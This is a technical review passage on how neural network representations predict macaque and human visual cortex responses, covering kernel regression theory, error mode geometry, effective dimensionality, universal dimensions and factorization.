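Producing a response of a given size along direction i takes squared weights proportional to 1/λ_i. The smallest weights that fit the training responses therefore rely mainly on directions with large eigenvalues. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan proved that, for any number of training images, E_i is smaller for directions with larger eigenvalues, an ordering they call spectral bias. Among directions that are already well learned, a direction with a tenth of another's eigenvalue has a hundred times as much error for the same response variance.

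A network therefore needs few images to predict responses that lie mostly along its top eigenvectors. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan illustrated this with handwritten digits, using inner products derived from a very wide two-layer network. The eigenvalues for images of 0s and 1s were very similar to those for images of 8s and 9s, but the regression needed fewer examples to separate 0s from 1s because more of the variance in their labels lay along the top eigenvectors.

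For a fixed eigenspectrum, moving response variance towards the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues always lowers the expected error. But two networks used to predict the same neurons usually differ in both eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and one network's worse eigenspectrum can offset its better alignment with the responses, giving both networks the same expected error. The eigenspectrum alone, or a summary of it such as effective dimensionality, therefore does not determine the error.

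Because total learnability is fixed, no network can predict everything well. Increasing one eigenvalue helps the regression learn that direction but can only hurt its learning of the others. Simon and colleagues checked the total using ten points on a circle and ten independent response patterns. For kernel regression, the total equaled the number of training points exactly, and for wide networks trained in the ordinary way it came close.

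### Summarizing the error with a radius and a dimension

The terms W_iE_i are the error modes, the contributions of the separate eigenvectors to the prediction error. A dataset has as many of them as images, too many for easy comparison, so Canatar and colleagues reduced them to two numbers, the error mode radius and the error mode dimension:

R_em = √( Σ (W_iE_i)² )

D_em = ( Σ W_iE_i )² / Σ (W_iE_i)²

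If k eigenvectors contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, D_em is k. If a single eigenvector accounts for all the error, D_em is 1 and R_em equals the whole error. Multiplying R_em by the square root of D_em cancels the sum of squares and leaves ΣW_iE_i, so

E_g = R_em √D_em

An error of 0.4 could thus come from four equal contributions of 0.1, with a radius of 0.2, or from a hundred equal contributions of 0.004, with a radius of 0.04. Once the prediction error is known, the radius and dimension determine each other, so together they add only one more number.

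### Two networks with the same error

In an idealized example, two very different networks have the same prediction error. Both have Gaussian features, and the regression uses 600 training images and no penalty. Network A has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, and linear combinations of its features can express all the response variance. Network B has 300 equal eigenvalues, and its features can express 80% of the variance.

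In network A, the 1,000 directions share 600 units of learnability equally, so each gets 0.6. The part missed on average contributes 0.4² = 0.16. γ is 1,000 × 0.6² / 600 = 0.6, so the prediction error is 0.16 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.4. In general, N equal eigenvalues give an error of 1 − p/N when p is below N. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan confirmed this rule in simulations with 800 Gaussian features.

Network B has fewer directions with nonzero eigenvalues than there are training images, so the learnability of each of these directions is 1. The remaining 20% of the response variance lies in directions with eigenvalue zero, and no number of images will make it predictable from these features. It also adds to the error because it acts like noise during training, and the regression partly fits it with unrelated features. γ is 300/600 = 0.5, which doubles the error from 0.2 to 0.4.

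The two networks get the same score for different reasons: network A has all the features it needs but too few images to find the right weights, while network B has enough images but lacks some of the features. An experimenter could not tell from the two scores alone that more data would help network A far more.

The radius R_em and dimension D_em can distinguish the two networks. If the response variance is spread evenly over network A's 1,000 directions, each direction contributes 0.0004 to the error, so D_em is 1,000 and R_em is about 0.013. If network B's missing 20% is spread evenly over 10 directions, each contributes 0.04, so D_em is 10 and R_em is about 0.126.

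Networks with different geometries can also have the same radius and dimension. If the response variance lay evenly in just 10 of network A's 1,000 directions, its prediction error would still be 0.4, because all its directions are equally hard to learn, but those 10 would now contribute 0.04 each. Its radius and dimension would then match network B's exactly, even though network A has 1,000 usable directions and network B has 300.

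The error modes also don't show where the error appears. Bordelon and colleagues warn that their approximation makes each mode's error depend only on the response variance in that mode, which may not hold in a full treatment. For network B, the formula assigns the whole error of 0.4 to the 10 missing directions. Simon and colleagues' equation for the scatter of the fitted weights instead places half of it in the 300 directions that the features can express. Counting errors where they appear would give a dimension of about 39 instead of 10, so D_em is best understood as the number of directions the error comes from.

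Pooling the recording sites also hides which ones a network predicts well. E_i depends only on the eigenvalues, so it is the same for every site, but each site has its own alignment coefficients. Two networks could therefore predict different sites well and still have the same pooled error.

### Why rankings depend on the number of training images

Networks A and B have the same prediction error at 600 training images, but different errors at most other training set sizes. With p training images, network A's error is 1 − p/1,000, which falls in a straight line. Network B's error is 0.8(1 − p/300) + 0.2/(1 − p/300) when p is below 300, and 0.2/(1 − 300/p) when p is above 300.

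| Training images | Error of network A | Error of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 550 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Network B predicts better up to 180 images because it has fewer directions to learn. Network A is better from 180 to 500, network B is very slightly better from 500 to 600, and network A is better at every larger number of images.

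Network B's error becomes extremely large at around 300 images. At that point, the regression has just enough weights to fit every training response, including the part that the network's features cannot express, but the resulting weights are very inaccurate. The error falls again with more images. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) analysed this kind of peak, known as double descent, for unpenalized regression in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*.

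A ridge penalty reduces the peak and can also make the two networks' errors differ. With the best penalty for each network, network B's error at 600 images drops to about 0.34, while network A's stays at 0.40 because it has no noise for the penalty to suppress. Setting the penalty differently could therefore lead to different conclusions about which of these networks is better, even with the same images and neurons.

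Real eigenspectra fall off gradually, but the same logic applies. With few training images, directions with small eigenvalues still have nearly all their initial error, so a network predicts well if its top directions capture much of the response variance. With more images, the regression starts to fit the directions with smaller eigenvalues, and differences in those directions can change the ranking. Canatar and colleagues saw the ranking change among stages of a single network, ResNet18. Of the stages they plotted for IT, one late stage had the lowest error with few training images and the highest with many.

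A ranking based on 81 training textures, as in the V1 and V2 analyses, should therefore depend more on the top directions than a ranking based on 1,920 object images. Measuring the error at several training-set sizes would reveal some of the differences that a single score hides.

### What the theory assumes

The formula gives an average over possible training sets, and its derivation assumes that there are many images. It often works for surprisingly small sets, although individual results then vary widely around the average. The derivations also approximate the features as Gaussian. The main support for this approximation is that the predicted errors match those of actual regressions, on handwritten digits and other data as well as in simulations.

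Canatar and colleagues also assume that the neural responses contain no noise. The theory can include noise, but noise has the same effect as response variance in directions with eigenvalue zero, so it is hard to distinguish from missing features. Network B's missing 20% could just as well be variability in the recordings, which a better network would not remove. Noise that is independent from image to image also adds about equally to the response along every eigenvector, including the many with small eigenvalues, so it probably makes the error look more spread out than it is.

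The eigenvalues also describe the network's responses to a limited set of images, and the same network can have a very different eigenspectrum for textures than for natural scenes. Estimates from a finite sample tend to be too low for the smallest eigenvalues, which matter most when the training set is large. Canatar and colleagues found that the theoretical and measured errors agreed less well as the share of images used for training increased.

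Their reported prediction error is also lower than the error on held-out images, because they sum the squared error over the whole image set, including the training images. An almost unpenalized regression with so many features fits the training images nearly perfectly, so with 60% of the images used for training, the error on the held-out images alone is about 2.5 times the reported value. In the idealized example, 0.4 is the error on new images, and both networks predict a good deal of the response. On a real dataset with this split, a reported value of 0.4 would mean an error of about 1 on the held-out images, which is no better than predicting zero every time.

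## Measuring the geometry behind the scores of 32 networks

Networks A and B were idealized, so they show only that different geometries can give the same error. Canatar and colleagues also applied the formula to 32 real networks, using the texture recordings from V1 and V2 and the object recordings from V4 and IT. They chose 17 standard convolutional networks, 4 vision transformers, 4 versions of CORnet, 4 self-supervised networks and 3 networks trained on adversarial images. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 46% to 86%.

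They took activations after each intermediate convolution and its nonlinearity, or after each transformer block, which gave 516 model stages. For each stage and area, they fitted a ridge regression with a penalty of 10⁻¹⁴ to a random 60% of the images, measured the prediction error, and averaged it over five random draws. They also calculated the error from the stage's eigenvalues and alignment coefficients. The calculated and measured errors agreed closely, with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

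This agreement is good evidence for the formula's total error, but that is only the product of R_em and √D_em. Canatar and colleagues calculated the radius and dimension from the formula's individual error modes, which the regressions did not test separately. The formula's approximation is less certain for single modes than for their sum, so the values of R_em and D_em are less certain than the total error.

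### Reading the size of the errors

Because the reported errors include the training images, a network's error has to be below 0.4 before it predicts anything useful about new images. Differences between networks also look smaller than they would on the held-out images alone. A drop in reported error from 0.3 to 0.2 corresponds to a drop from 0.75 to 0.5 on the held-out images. The networks' ranking stays the same as long as every regression fits its training images perfectly.

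Although the results closely match Brain-Score's rankings, the correlation between ridge error and PLS score is only moderate, according to the paper's supplement. The correlation is strong when both regressions are scored by squared correlation on held-out images, even though the PLS regressions used 90% of the images for fitting. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring squared error instead of correlation, not from the choice of regression. Two stages with the same prediction error may still have somewhat different Brain-Score results.

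### Swapping eigenvalues and alignment coefficients

When one representation predicts an area better than another, the advantage could come from its eigenvalues, its alignment with the neural responses, or both. To separate these, Canatar and colleagues paired the eigenvalues of one representation, in order, with the alignment coefficients of the other and calculated the error this combination would have. The combination describes a hypothetical network that has the second representation's eigenvectors but varies along them as strongly as the first does along its own.

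A small example shows how to read such a swap. Take 100 images, 60 of them for training, and no penalty. One set of eigenvalues is flat, with all 100 equal. The other is steep, with the first 20 eigenvalues eight times as large as the remaining 80. The neural responses either have 80% of their variance along the first 20 eigenvectors or are spread evenly over all 100. The formula gives these errors:

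| | Responses mostly along the first 20 | Responses spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Steep eigenvalues | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Flat eigenvalues | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Suppose network C has the combination in the top left and network D the one in the bottom right. C's error is lower by 0.25, but giving D the alignment of C would not change D's error, and giving D the eigenvalues of C would raise it. D's error falls only if both are swapped, so there is no sensible way to split the difference between alignment and eigenvalues. A swap gives a clear answer only if one of the two lowers the error whichever version of the other it is paired with.

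### Early and late stages

As in earlier studies, early stages predicted V1 best and late stages predicted IT best. Canatar and colleagues then swapped the eigenvalues and alignment coefficients of the first and last stages of each network.

For IT, the late stage's alignment coefficients gave a lower error, mainly through a smaller R_em, while D_em changed little. For V1, the early stage's eigenvalues gave a lower error with either set of alignment coefficients, along with a smaller R_em and a larger D_em. Swapping the alignment coefficients made little difference for V1.

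The IT result fits the usual view that later stages develop features closer to those of IT. The V1 result is harder to interpret, because a network's eigenvalues depend on the images but not on the neurons. In an adversarially trained ResNet50 that Canatar and colleagues examined in detail, the eigenvalues of early stages fell off more slowly than those of late stages for the texture images, but faster for the object images. Part of the early stages' advantage in V1 may therefore come from the textures.

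Part of the V1 result may also come from the weak penalty. In the example with 100 images, flat eigenvalues give a lower error than steep ones when the responses are spread evenly (0.40 against 0.50). But an error of 0.40 means the regression does not usefully predict new images, and the steep eigenvalues do worse only because the regression overfits, which a stronger penalty would limit. The survey does not show how much of the V1 result would remain under a stronger penalty.

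### Trained and untrained networks

Training clearly lowered the prediction error in V2, V4 and IT, but only slightly in V1. Canatar and colleagues found similar results in V1 with natural images instead of textures, using Cadena and colleagues' recordings of responses to 1,250 images and then a subset of 135 of those images.

In V2, V4 and IT, training reduced R_em but increased D_em. Since the error is R_em√D_em, doubling D_em would by itself raise the error by 41%, and R_em would have to fall by more than 29% for the network to improve. In these areas R_em fell enough that trained networks had less error overall, though it was spread over more eigenvectors.

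The increase in D_em may partly reflect noise in the recordings, which makes up more of the remaining error once training has removed a few large contributions, so the increase is not necessarily a drawback of training.

The swap, done with a trained and an untrained ResNet50 on the IT recordings, gave a clearer result than it did for V1. The trained network's alignment coefficients gave a low error with either set of eigenvalues. Exchanging the eigenvalues barely changed the error, even though the untrained network's eigenvalues fell off much faster. It did change the geometry of the error, as the untrained network's eigenvalues gave a lower D_em and a slightly higher R_em.

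So training improves prediction, at least for ResNet50 and these images, because the eigenvectors match the patterns in IT responses better. Training also spread the network's variance over more directions, but that alone did not lower the error, so it can't be the whole explanation for why trained networks predict IT well.

### Adversarial training

The most informative comparison for the question of equal scores is between a standard ResNet50 and one trained on adversarial images. The main version of the adversarial training limited the overall size of the change to each image. A second version limited how much any single pixel could change and gave very similar results.

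The early stages of the adversarially trained network predicted V1 with lower error than those of the standard network. R_em fell and D_em hardly changed, so the improvement was spread fairly evenly across the error modes. When Canatar and colleagues ran the swap on all 16 stages of the two networks, the adversarially trained network's alignment coefficients gave a lower V1 error at every stage. The choice of eigenvalues made almost no difference in the first eight stages but mattered in the last eight.

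The trade-off that the theory allows occurred in the late stages, where the standard and adversarially trained networks had the same V1 error although the adversarially trained network had better alignment. Its eigenvalues must therefore have been worse for predicting these responses, by about enough to cancel the advantage. Comparing scores alone would miss both differences.

The two networks also had nearly the same error in V2, V4 and IT, but the adversarially trained one had a lower D_em and a higher R_em, meaning that fewer eigenvectors accounted for its error and each contributed more. Their ImageNet accuracies also differ, at 56% for the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 81% for the standard ResNet50 in the survey. This comparison is the survey's best evidence that similar scores can hide different representations, though it covers only one architecture.

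In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) examined the V1 result using eigenvalues instead. Theory suggests that a representation is less sensitive to small changes in an image if its eigenvalues decay as a power law with an exponent of at least one. They found such exponents in the V1 responses of mice and macaques. Networks that resisted adversarial images predicted macaque V1 responses better and matched its eigenspectrum and preferred spatial frequencies more closely.

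These findings are compatible with the swap. Kong and colleagues compared a network's eigenspectrum with that of the neurons, but the formula for the prediction error doesn't include this comparison, so adversarial training could bring the two eigenspectra closer together while the gain in prediction comes from the eigenvectors. The better match in spatial frequency is also consistent with this explanation, since a change in the patterns that units prefer would probably change the eigenvectors.

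Other kinds of training can also improve on a standard network in early areas. Yerxa and colleagues trained each stage of an AlexNet separately on short artificial videos, with a larger region and a longer interval at each later stage. Their network predicted V1, V2 and V4 better than both the ordinary AlexNet and an adversarially trained version.

### How different were the geometries?

Across the 516 stages, Canatar and colleagues found that R_em and D_em varied even among stages with similar errors. But most of the visible pattern followed depth within a network. Differences between architectures were less prominent, and a supervised ResNet50 was not clearly distinct from ResNet50s trained with the self-supervised methods SimCLR, MoCo and Barlow Twins.

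This weakens the result as an explanation of near-ties on Brain-Score, where each network is represented by a single well-performing stage. An early stage of one network and a late stage of another may have the same error but very different geometries, and we would learn little from that about how the networks' best stages compare.

The networks occupied a limited region of the possible R_em and D_em values, though the researchers had expected a wider spread at each level of error. They suggest that this may be due to biases shared by the architectures, or to a mathematical link between the two quantities. Another possibility is that every network was predicting the same neurons with the same noise. If much of the error comes from variation that no network can predict, even different networks will have similar error modes.

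Two networks with equal values of R_em and D_em can still differ in geometry, as the example of networks A and B illustrated. Both values also depend on the images and neurons used, not only on the network, so the same stage has one R_em for V1 and another for IT.

They also pool all recording sites, whereas *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) compares networks on each of the 103 V2 neurons separately, using explained variance adjusted for noise.

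### The images and the penalty

The survey's weakest data are for V1 and V2, where each regression had only 81 training images. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* also points out that simple synthetic textures may not require a complex representation. These data could therefore hide differences between networks that would matter for natural scenes. The survey also had only one dataset each for V2, V4 and IT, so it is unclear which results are due to the cortical area and which to the images.

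Canatar and colleagues suggest selecting image sets that make the networks' eigenspectra as different as possible. An experimenter could do this before recording anything, because computing the eigenspectra takes only the networks and the images. It would not guarantee different scores, because if the neurons respond mostly along directions where the networks already agree, changes elsewhere in the eigenspectrum will have little effect on the error.

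In a side analysis, the team averaged each filter's activations over the image, which left far fewer features. The near-zero penalty then led to unusually high errors at several stages, so the team switched to the best penalty for each stage.

A different penalty would change the total error, and it could also change R_em, D_em and the outcome of a swap, because the penalty enters the equation for κ, which affects every error mode. Canatar and colleagues propose choosing the penalty separately for each network and stage, or even for each neuron. Until someone does this, the advantage of early-stage eigenvalues in V1 deserves the most caution, because it is the result that depends most on overfitting.

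### What a small sample of neurons does to the geometry

The recordings contain 88 to 168 sites per area, out of a far larger population. Two later papers that share authors with the survey examine how such small samples distort comparisons between networks and brains.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) studied the eigenvectors of the neural population's own Gram matrix in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. With few recorded neurons, the estimated eigenvectors with large eigenvalues remain fairly accurate, but those with small eigenvalues become mixtures of many true eigenvectors. As a result, similarity measures are too low, by different amounts for different networks.

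In one simulation, the first model overlapped with the brain mainly on its top three eigenvectors and the second on the next three. By a measure based on the top ten eigenvectors, the second model was truly more similar to the brain. With 200 images and only 30 sampled neurons, however, the first model appeared more similar, because the sampling had blurred the eigenvectors where the second model overlapped with the brain.

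The correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law and estimates how steeply they fall. It uses this estimate to calculate how much the sampled eigenvectors should have mixed, then searches for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. In simulations where the true similarity was 1, it recovered values close to 1 from about 20 neurons. Applied to 20 of the 103 V2 neurons, it consistently raised the estimated similarity of the networks. The V2 result shows how large the correction is, but it can't show whether the correction is accurate because the true similarity is unknown.

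The power-law assumption comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), which reported that the variance of the nth principal component in mouse visual cortex is proportional to 1/n. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* re-examines this relationship with methods designed for noisy recordings. Kang and colleagues mention a power law that changes slope partway as a possible refinement.

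Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived the size of the distortion for CKA. If all of a network's units are available but only Q neurons, a standard estimate of CKA is too low by a factor of about

1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/Q)

where d is the effective dimensionality of the neural population. With 100 neurons and a dimensionality of 100, the factor is 0.71, and a true CKA of 0.60 would appear as 0.43. Showing more images does not help. Their improved estimator leaves out the products of each neuron with itself, which cause the bias, and they applied it to the THINGS recordings from V1, V4 and IT.

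It is less clear whether the same problem affects the prediction error. Kang and colleagues note that the alignment coefficients strictly require the eigenvalues of the full population, and they leave regression to future work. The total error is probably affected much less than CKA. The network's eigenvectors do not depend on the recordings, and the neural variance along each eigenvector is a sum over neurons, so a random sample of neurons should give about the right share of the variance on average.

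R_em is more vulnerable because it squares these shares, which turns random variation into an upward bias. If the neurons are a random sample and their responses along each eigenvector are roughly Gaussian, the average squared share is too large by a factor of about 1 + 2/N for N neurons. That makes D_em about 2% too low with 102 neurons and 9% too low with 20. The bias will be larger if a few strongly responding neurons dominate. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) captures this imbalance with an effective fraction of neurons, those with a large overall response. Still, for samples of this size, the missing neurons seem a smaller problem than the missing images.

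### Looking from the brain's side

Error modes are also limited for comparing networks because each network has its own eigenvectors. The fifth error mode of a ResNet and the fifth of a vision transformer correspond to different patterns across the images, so two lists of error modes cannot show whether the networks miss the same part of the neural response.

In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) avoided this by working with directions in the brain's response space, which are the same for every network. They used fMRI responses from eight people who each viewed the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repetitions in half and predicted one half from the other to find response patterns that recur reliably. Then they predicted the responses from a network and measured how much of each reliable pattern lay within the space of the predicted responses.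 A value of 1 means the pattern lies entirely within that space.

They did the same with other people's brain responses in place of a network's, which gives a standard for what a good model should recover. On average, another person's responses recovered 0.96 of the most reliable pattern and 0.87 of the top ten, weighted by reliability.

The comparison covered trained and randomly initialized versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. In some cases the two versions had similar prediction accuracy but recovered different patterns in the brain's response. This shows more directly than a difference in R_em and D_em that similar scores can hide differences, because it identifies which part of the response each network captures. The evidence comes only from early and intermediate visual areas, and from a signal that pools the activity of many neurons. The top three patterns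 carried 89% of the total reliability weight, which leaves much less room for networks to differ than recordings from individual neurons might.

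## Surveys of features: does high dimensionality or shared content explain the scores?

If high-scoring networks share a property, it might explain why they predict visual cortex about equally well. Several groups have looked for such a property by measuring candidates in many networks and correlating them with the networks' scores. The first candidate was the number of directions in which a network's features vary.

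### High-dimensional networks predict IT better

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner measured this number as effective dimensionality, which they calculated from the eigenvalues:

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Ten equal eigenvalues give a value of 10. One eigenvalue of 10 and ten eigenvalues of 1 give only 400/110, or about 3.6, because the large eigenvalue dominates the sum of squares.

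They studied 568 convolutional stages from 46 networks, most of them ResNets and the rest AlexNet, VGG-16 and SqueezeNet networks. Some were trained to classify objects, some were trained without labels or on other visual tasks, and some were untrained. To measure a stage's effective dimensionality, they ran 10,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and averaged each channel (the map of activations that one filter produces) over all positions in the image. They took the IT scores from Brain-Score's PLS procedure.

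Elmoznino and Bonner found that stages with higher effective dimensionality predicted IT better, and the relation was strong. It held when they compared only networks with the same architecture at the same stage, so neither depth nor the number of units explains it. It also held separately among untrained, supervised and self-supervised networks, with RSA in place of regression, and in human fMRI data. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation too, because Elmoznino and Bonner computed the scores on held-out images and reduced every stage to 1,000 principal components before the regression.

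The relation was weaker in V2 and V4, and they found none in V1. They suggest this is because the textures are simple and because nearly every network develops the edge detectors that predict V1. Another possibility is that each area has its own best dimensionality. When they fitted inverted-U curves to the results, the curve peaked at a higher dimensionality for V2 than for V1, and for IT than for V4.

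The best stages had eigenspectra that fell off roughly as 1/n. An eigenspectrum of exactly that form with 1,000 directions has an effective dimensionality of about 34. Effective dimensionality can therefore be modest even when there is a long tail of small eigenvalues.

Stages with higher effective dimensionality were also better at classifying objects from new categories, a task that involves no brain data. Elmoznino and Bonner took 50 object categories that the networks had never seen in training, averaged the features of 50 images per category, and assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. Effective dimensionality therefore seems to be a sign of generally useful features, which could help predict IT for the same reason that they help classify new objects.

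### Why more dimensions could help

Elmoznino and Bonner used simulations to work out when dimensionality should matter. They assumed that natural images vary along many directions, and that the brain and each network represent some of them. The simulated networks differed in effective dimensionality and in "alignment pressure", the tendency for a network's strong directions to coincide with the brain's.

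Dimensionality could have related to the scores in three ways. In the alignment regime, networks differ much more in alignment than in dimensionality, so dimensionality doesn't predict the score. Most modellers implicitly assume this when they look for the right architecture or training task. In the joint regime, alignment is best at a particular dimensionality, so the scores peak there and fall off on either side. In the dimensionality regime, networks differ greatly in dimensionality and all have at least a moderate chance of overlapping with the brain, so the networks with the most dimensions tend to score highest.

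To illustrate the last regime, suppose natural images vary in 1,000 directions, the brain represents 20 of them, and each network represents a random selection. A network with 100 directions will include two of the brain's 20 on average, while one with 500 will include ten. The second network predicts the brain better, although nothing about its design resembles the brain. A network that represented only the brain's 20 directions would predict it better than either.

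The expected share would be the same if the brain represented 500 directions instead of 20. Elmoznino and Bonner therefore stress that their result does not reveal the dimensionality of visual cortex. High-dimensional networks should generally predict neural responses better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that the variance of human fMRI responses to natural scenes follows a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions. If macaque IT is similar, the usual 168 recording sites capture only a small part of its dimensions.

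### Why other surveys found no relation

Canatar and colleagues repeated the test on their 516 stages and found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error in any of the four areas. They expected this because, in their formula, the error also depends on the eigenvectors. Conwell and colleagues compared diverse trained networks with human visual cortex and found no relation either, although trained networks had a higher effective dimensionality than untrained ones.

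The analyses measured different things, however:

| Analysis | Networks | Features used for effective dimensionality | Relation with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmoznino and Bonner, main result | 46 convolutional networks, mostly ResNets | Channel averages | Strong in IT |
| Elmoznino and Bonner, check | Same | All activations | Positive but weaker |
| Canatar and colleagues, main result | 32 networks of many kinds | All activations | None of any strength |
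| Canatar and colleagues, check | Same set | Channel averages | Fairly strong in IT |
| Conwell and colleagues | Best stage of many kinds of network | Channels and positions mixed | None among trained networks |

Averaging over positions can reverse which of two networks has the higher effective dimensionality. Suppose one network has a single edge detector repeated at 100 positions and is shown 100 images that each contain one edge at a different position. Its full activations vary in 99 directions, but its channel average is the same for every image and so has no variance. A second network has 10 channels that respond to 10 unrelated textures, each filling the whole image. If the channels vary equally, its effective dimensionality is 10 both before and after averaging.

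Elmoznino and Bonner prefer the channel average because it reflects how many kinds of feature a network has. The full activations also reflect how smoothly each feature varies across the image, which they consider less informative.

When Canatar and colleagues averaged over positions too, the relation between effective dimensionality and the IT score returned. Their prediction errors were generally higher with the averaged features, so they concluded that averaging discards important variation and that dimensionality does not predict the score of the full representation. But they also compared the effective dimensionality of the averaged features with ordinary Brain-Score results, which used regression without spatial averaging. The correlation remained in IT, but in the other areas the relation was less regular and looked more like the joint regime.

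That second comparison supports Elmoznino and Bonner on the empirical point, at least for IT. Networks with more varied channels do tend to have higher ordinary scores, and the loss of spatial information in the regression does not create this link. The result does not contradict the theory, though. The eigenvalues of the channel averages do not appear in the formula, so their link with the score must be indirect. Perhaps networks with more varied channels have eigenvectors that capture more of the IT response.

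The choice of images also differs. Canatar and colleagues calculated effective dimensionality from the images shown to the monkeys, so the value can't exceed 135 for the 135 textures used in V1 and V2.

The dispute with Conwell and colleagues is mostly about architecture. Elmoznino and Bonner argue that normalization layers and other design details change the eigenspectrum without changing what the network has learned, so an effective dimensionality of 50 in a ResNet isn't comparable to 50 in a vision transformer. Pooling architectures can then make the relation between dimensionality and score much weaker than it is within each one. Suppose three networks of one type have effective dimensionalities of 10, 20 and 30, three of another type have 60, 70 and 80, and the scores in each group are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, in that order. The correlation is perfect within each group but only 0.31 across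 all six networks.

This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The near-ties on Brain-Score are between networks with different architectures. If effective dimensionality is not comparable across architectures, it can help explain why one ResNet predicts IT better than another, but not why a ResNet and a transformer score nearly the same.

One conflict remains after allowing for all this. With full activations, Elmoznino and Bonner still found a positive relation, but Canatar and colleagues did not. The two analyses used different networks, images and regression methods, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. Running both measures on the same ResNets and images would probably settle it.

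### Dimensions that many networks share

Mahner and colleagues studied the content of the dimensions rather than their number. For each of 162 networks, they used the responses at the penultimate stage to calculate the similarity between every pair of 22,248 THINGS photographs, then approximated the table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a value of zero or more, so it picks out a group of images, such as animals, food or things of a certain colour.

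They then measured how universal each dimension is. For every pair of networks, they matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other and squared the cosine similarity of each matched pair. A dimension's universality is the average of its squared similarities across all the other networks, corrected for chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean that every network has exactly the same dimension.

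The highest value was 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single network agree imperfectly, which sets a median ceiling of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reach about two thirds of what is possible. The ranking was almost the same in random subsets containing a fifth of the networks, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

Universal dimensions mostly distinguished kinds of objects. Human raters labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as semantic or as a mixture of semantic and visual, and found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal ones. In the most universal tenth, about 78% of the variance was between object categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

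Networks with more universal dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. Mahner and colleagues also split each network's dimensions at the median, and the universal half predicted IT significantly better than the model-specific half.

This split is the best evidence that the scores depend on what the dimensions represent as well as how many there are. Both halves contain 25 dimensions, so the number of dimensions cannot explain why the universal half scored higher. Its share of the network's own similarity structure cannot explain the difference either, because how much a dimension contributed to that structure was almost unrelated to its universality (median rank correlation of 0.08 within networks).

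The same result suggests how networks with different geometries could get similar scores. If two networks share the dimensions that predict IT and differ in the others, their scores will be close, even though the other dimensions make up just as much of their geometry. This is still a conjecture for the usual benchmarks, because Mahner and colleagues predicted IT from 50 dimensions of the penultimate stage, whereas the usual score comes from all the features of the best stage.

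Universality was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and to the number of parameters (0.08), and architecture had no significant effect. But universality was low in 25 ResNet50s that had each learned a single task, such as removing noise or estimating depth, from Taskonomy, a collection of images for comparing visual tasks. Their average was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the type of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all networks in the survey. If these networks also predict IT poorly, a good part of the correlation of 0.74 could come from the contrast between narrow and broad training. Similarly, the relation between accuracy and neural prediction looked just as convincing over the full range of networks but faded among the most accurate ones.

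*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) reports similar evidence from human fMRI. Among hundreds of thousands of dimensions from diverse networks, the ones most aligned with the brain were universal. Reducing each network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

A result of fewer than 10 shared dimensions seems hard to reconcile with the benefit of high dimensionality. The two findings may differ partly because they rest on different measures. Measures of representational similarity do not reweight the features, so a few strong directions can determine most of the result. Regression can also use weak directions if it has enough training images. A few shared dimensions could therefore account for most of the similarity while further dimensions still improve the predictions.

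### Factorized representations

A third possible explanation for the scores is how a network arranges different kinds of information. To recognize objects, a network must tell a dog from a truck whatever their pose. It can respond the same way to an object in every pose, which is invariance. It can also keep the information about pose but represent it in directions that do not overlap with those for identity, which Lindsey and Issa call factorization in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*.

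For a scene property such as pose, they define the two quantities as

factorization = 1 − (variance due to pose within the subspace of the other properties) / (variance due to pose)

invariance = 1 − (variance due to pose) / (variance due to all properties)

The subspace of the other properties is spanned by the principal components that hold 90% of the variance those properties cause. In the simplest case, pose and identity each move the responses along a single line. Factorization is then 1 if the lines are at right angles, 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they coincide. Invariance depends only on how far pose moves the responses, not on the angle.

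Lindsey and Issa made 100 composite scenes and changed one property at a time, with 10 versions each for background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. They measured factorization and invariance in a varied set of networks and compared them with how well the networks predicted 12 datasets covering V4, higher visual cortex and recognition behaviour in macaques and humans.

Networks with more factorization tended to match the data better for all four properties. Networks with more invariance to background and lighting also predicted the data better, but those with more invariance to pose or viewpoint did no better and sometimes did worse. That makes sense if IT keeps information about pose, as earlier recordings suggest. The pattern also held among ResNet50s alone, with RSA in place of regression, and when natural movies replaced the composite scenes.

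Lindsey and Issa tested whether factorization was just another sign of accurate object recognition by predicting the networks' scores from their classification performance, with and without factorization. Adding factorization improved the predictions for networks left out of the fit, but adding dimensionality did not. In the IT data, scores levelled off or fell among the best classifiers, but they rose steadily with a combination of classification performance and pose factorization. This suggests that some of the best classifiers score lower because they mix pose with identity.

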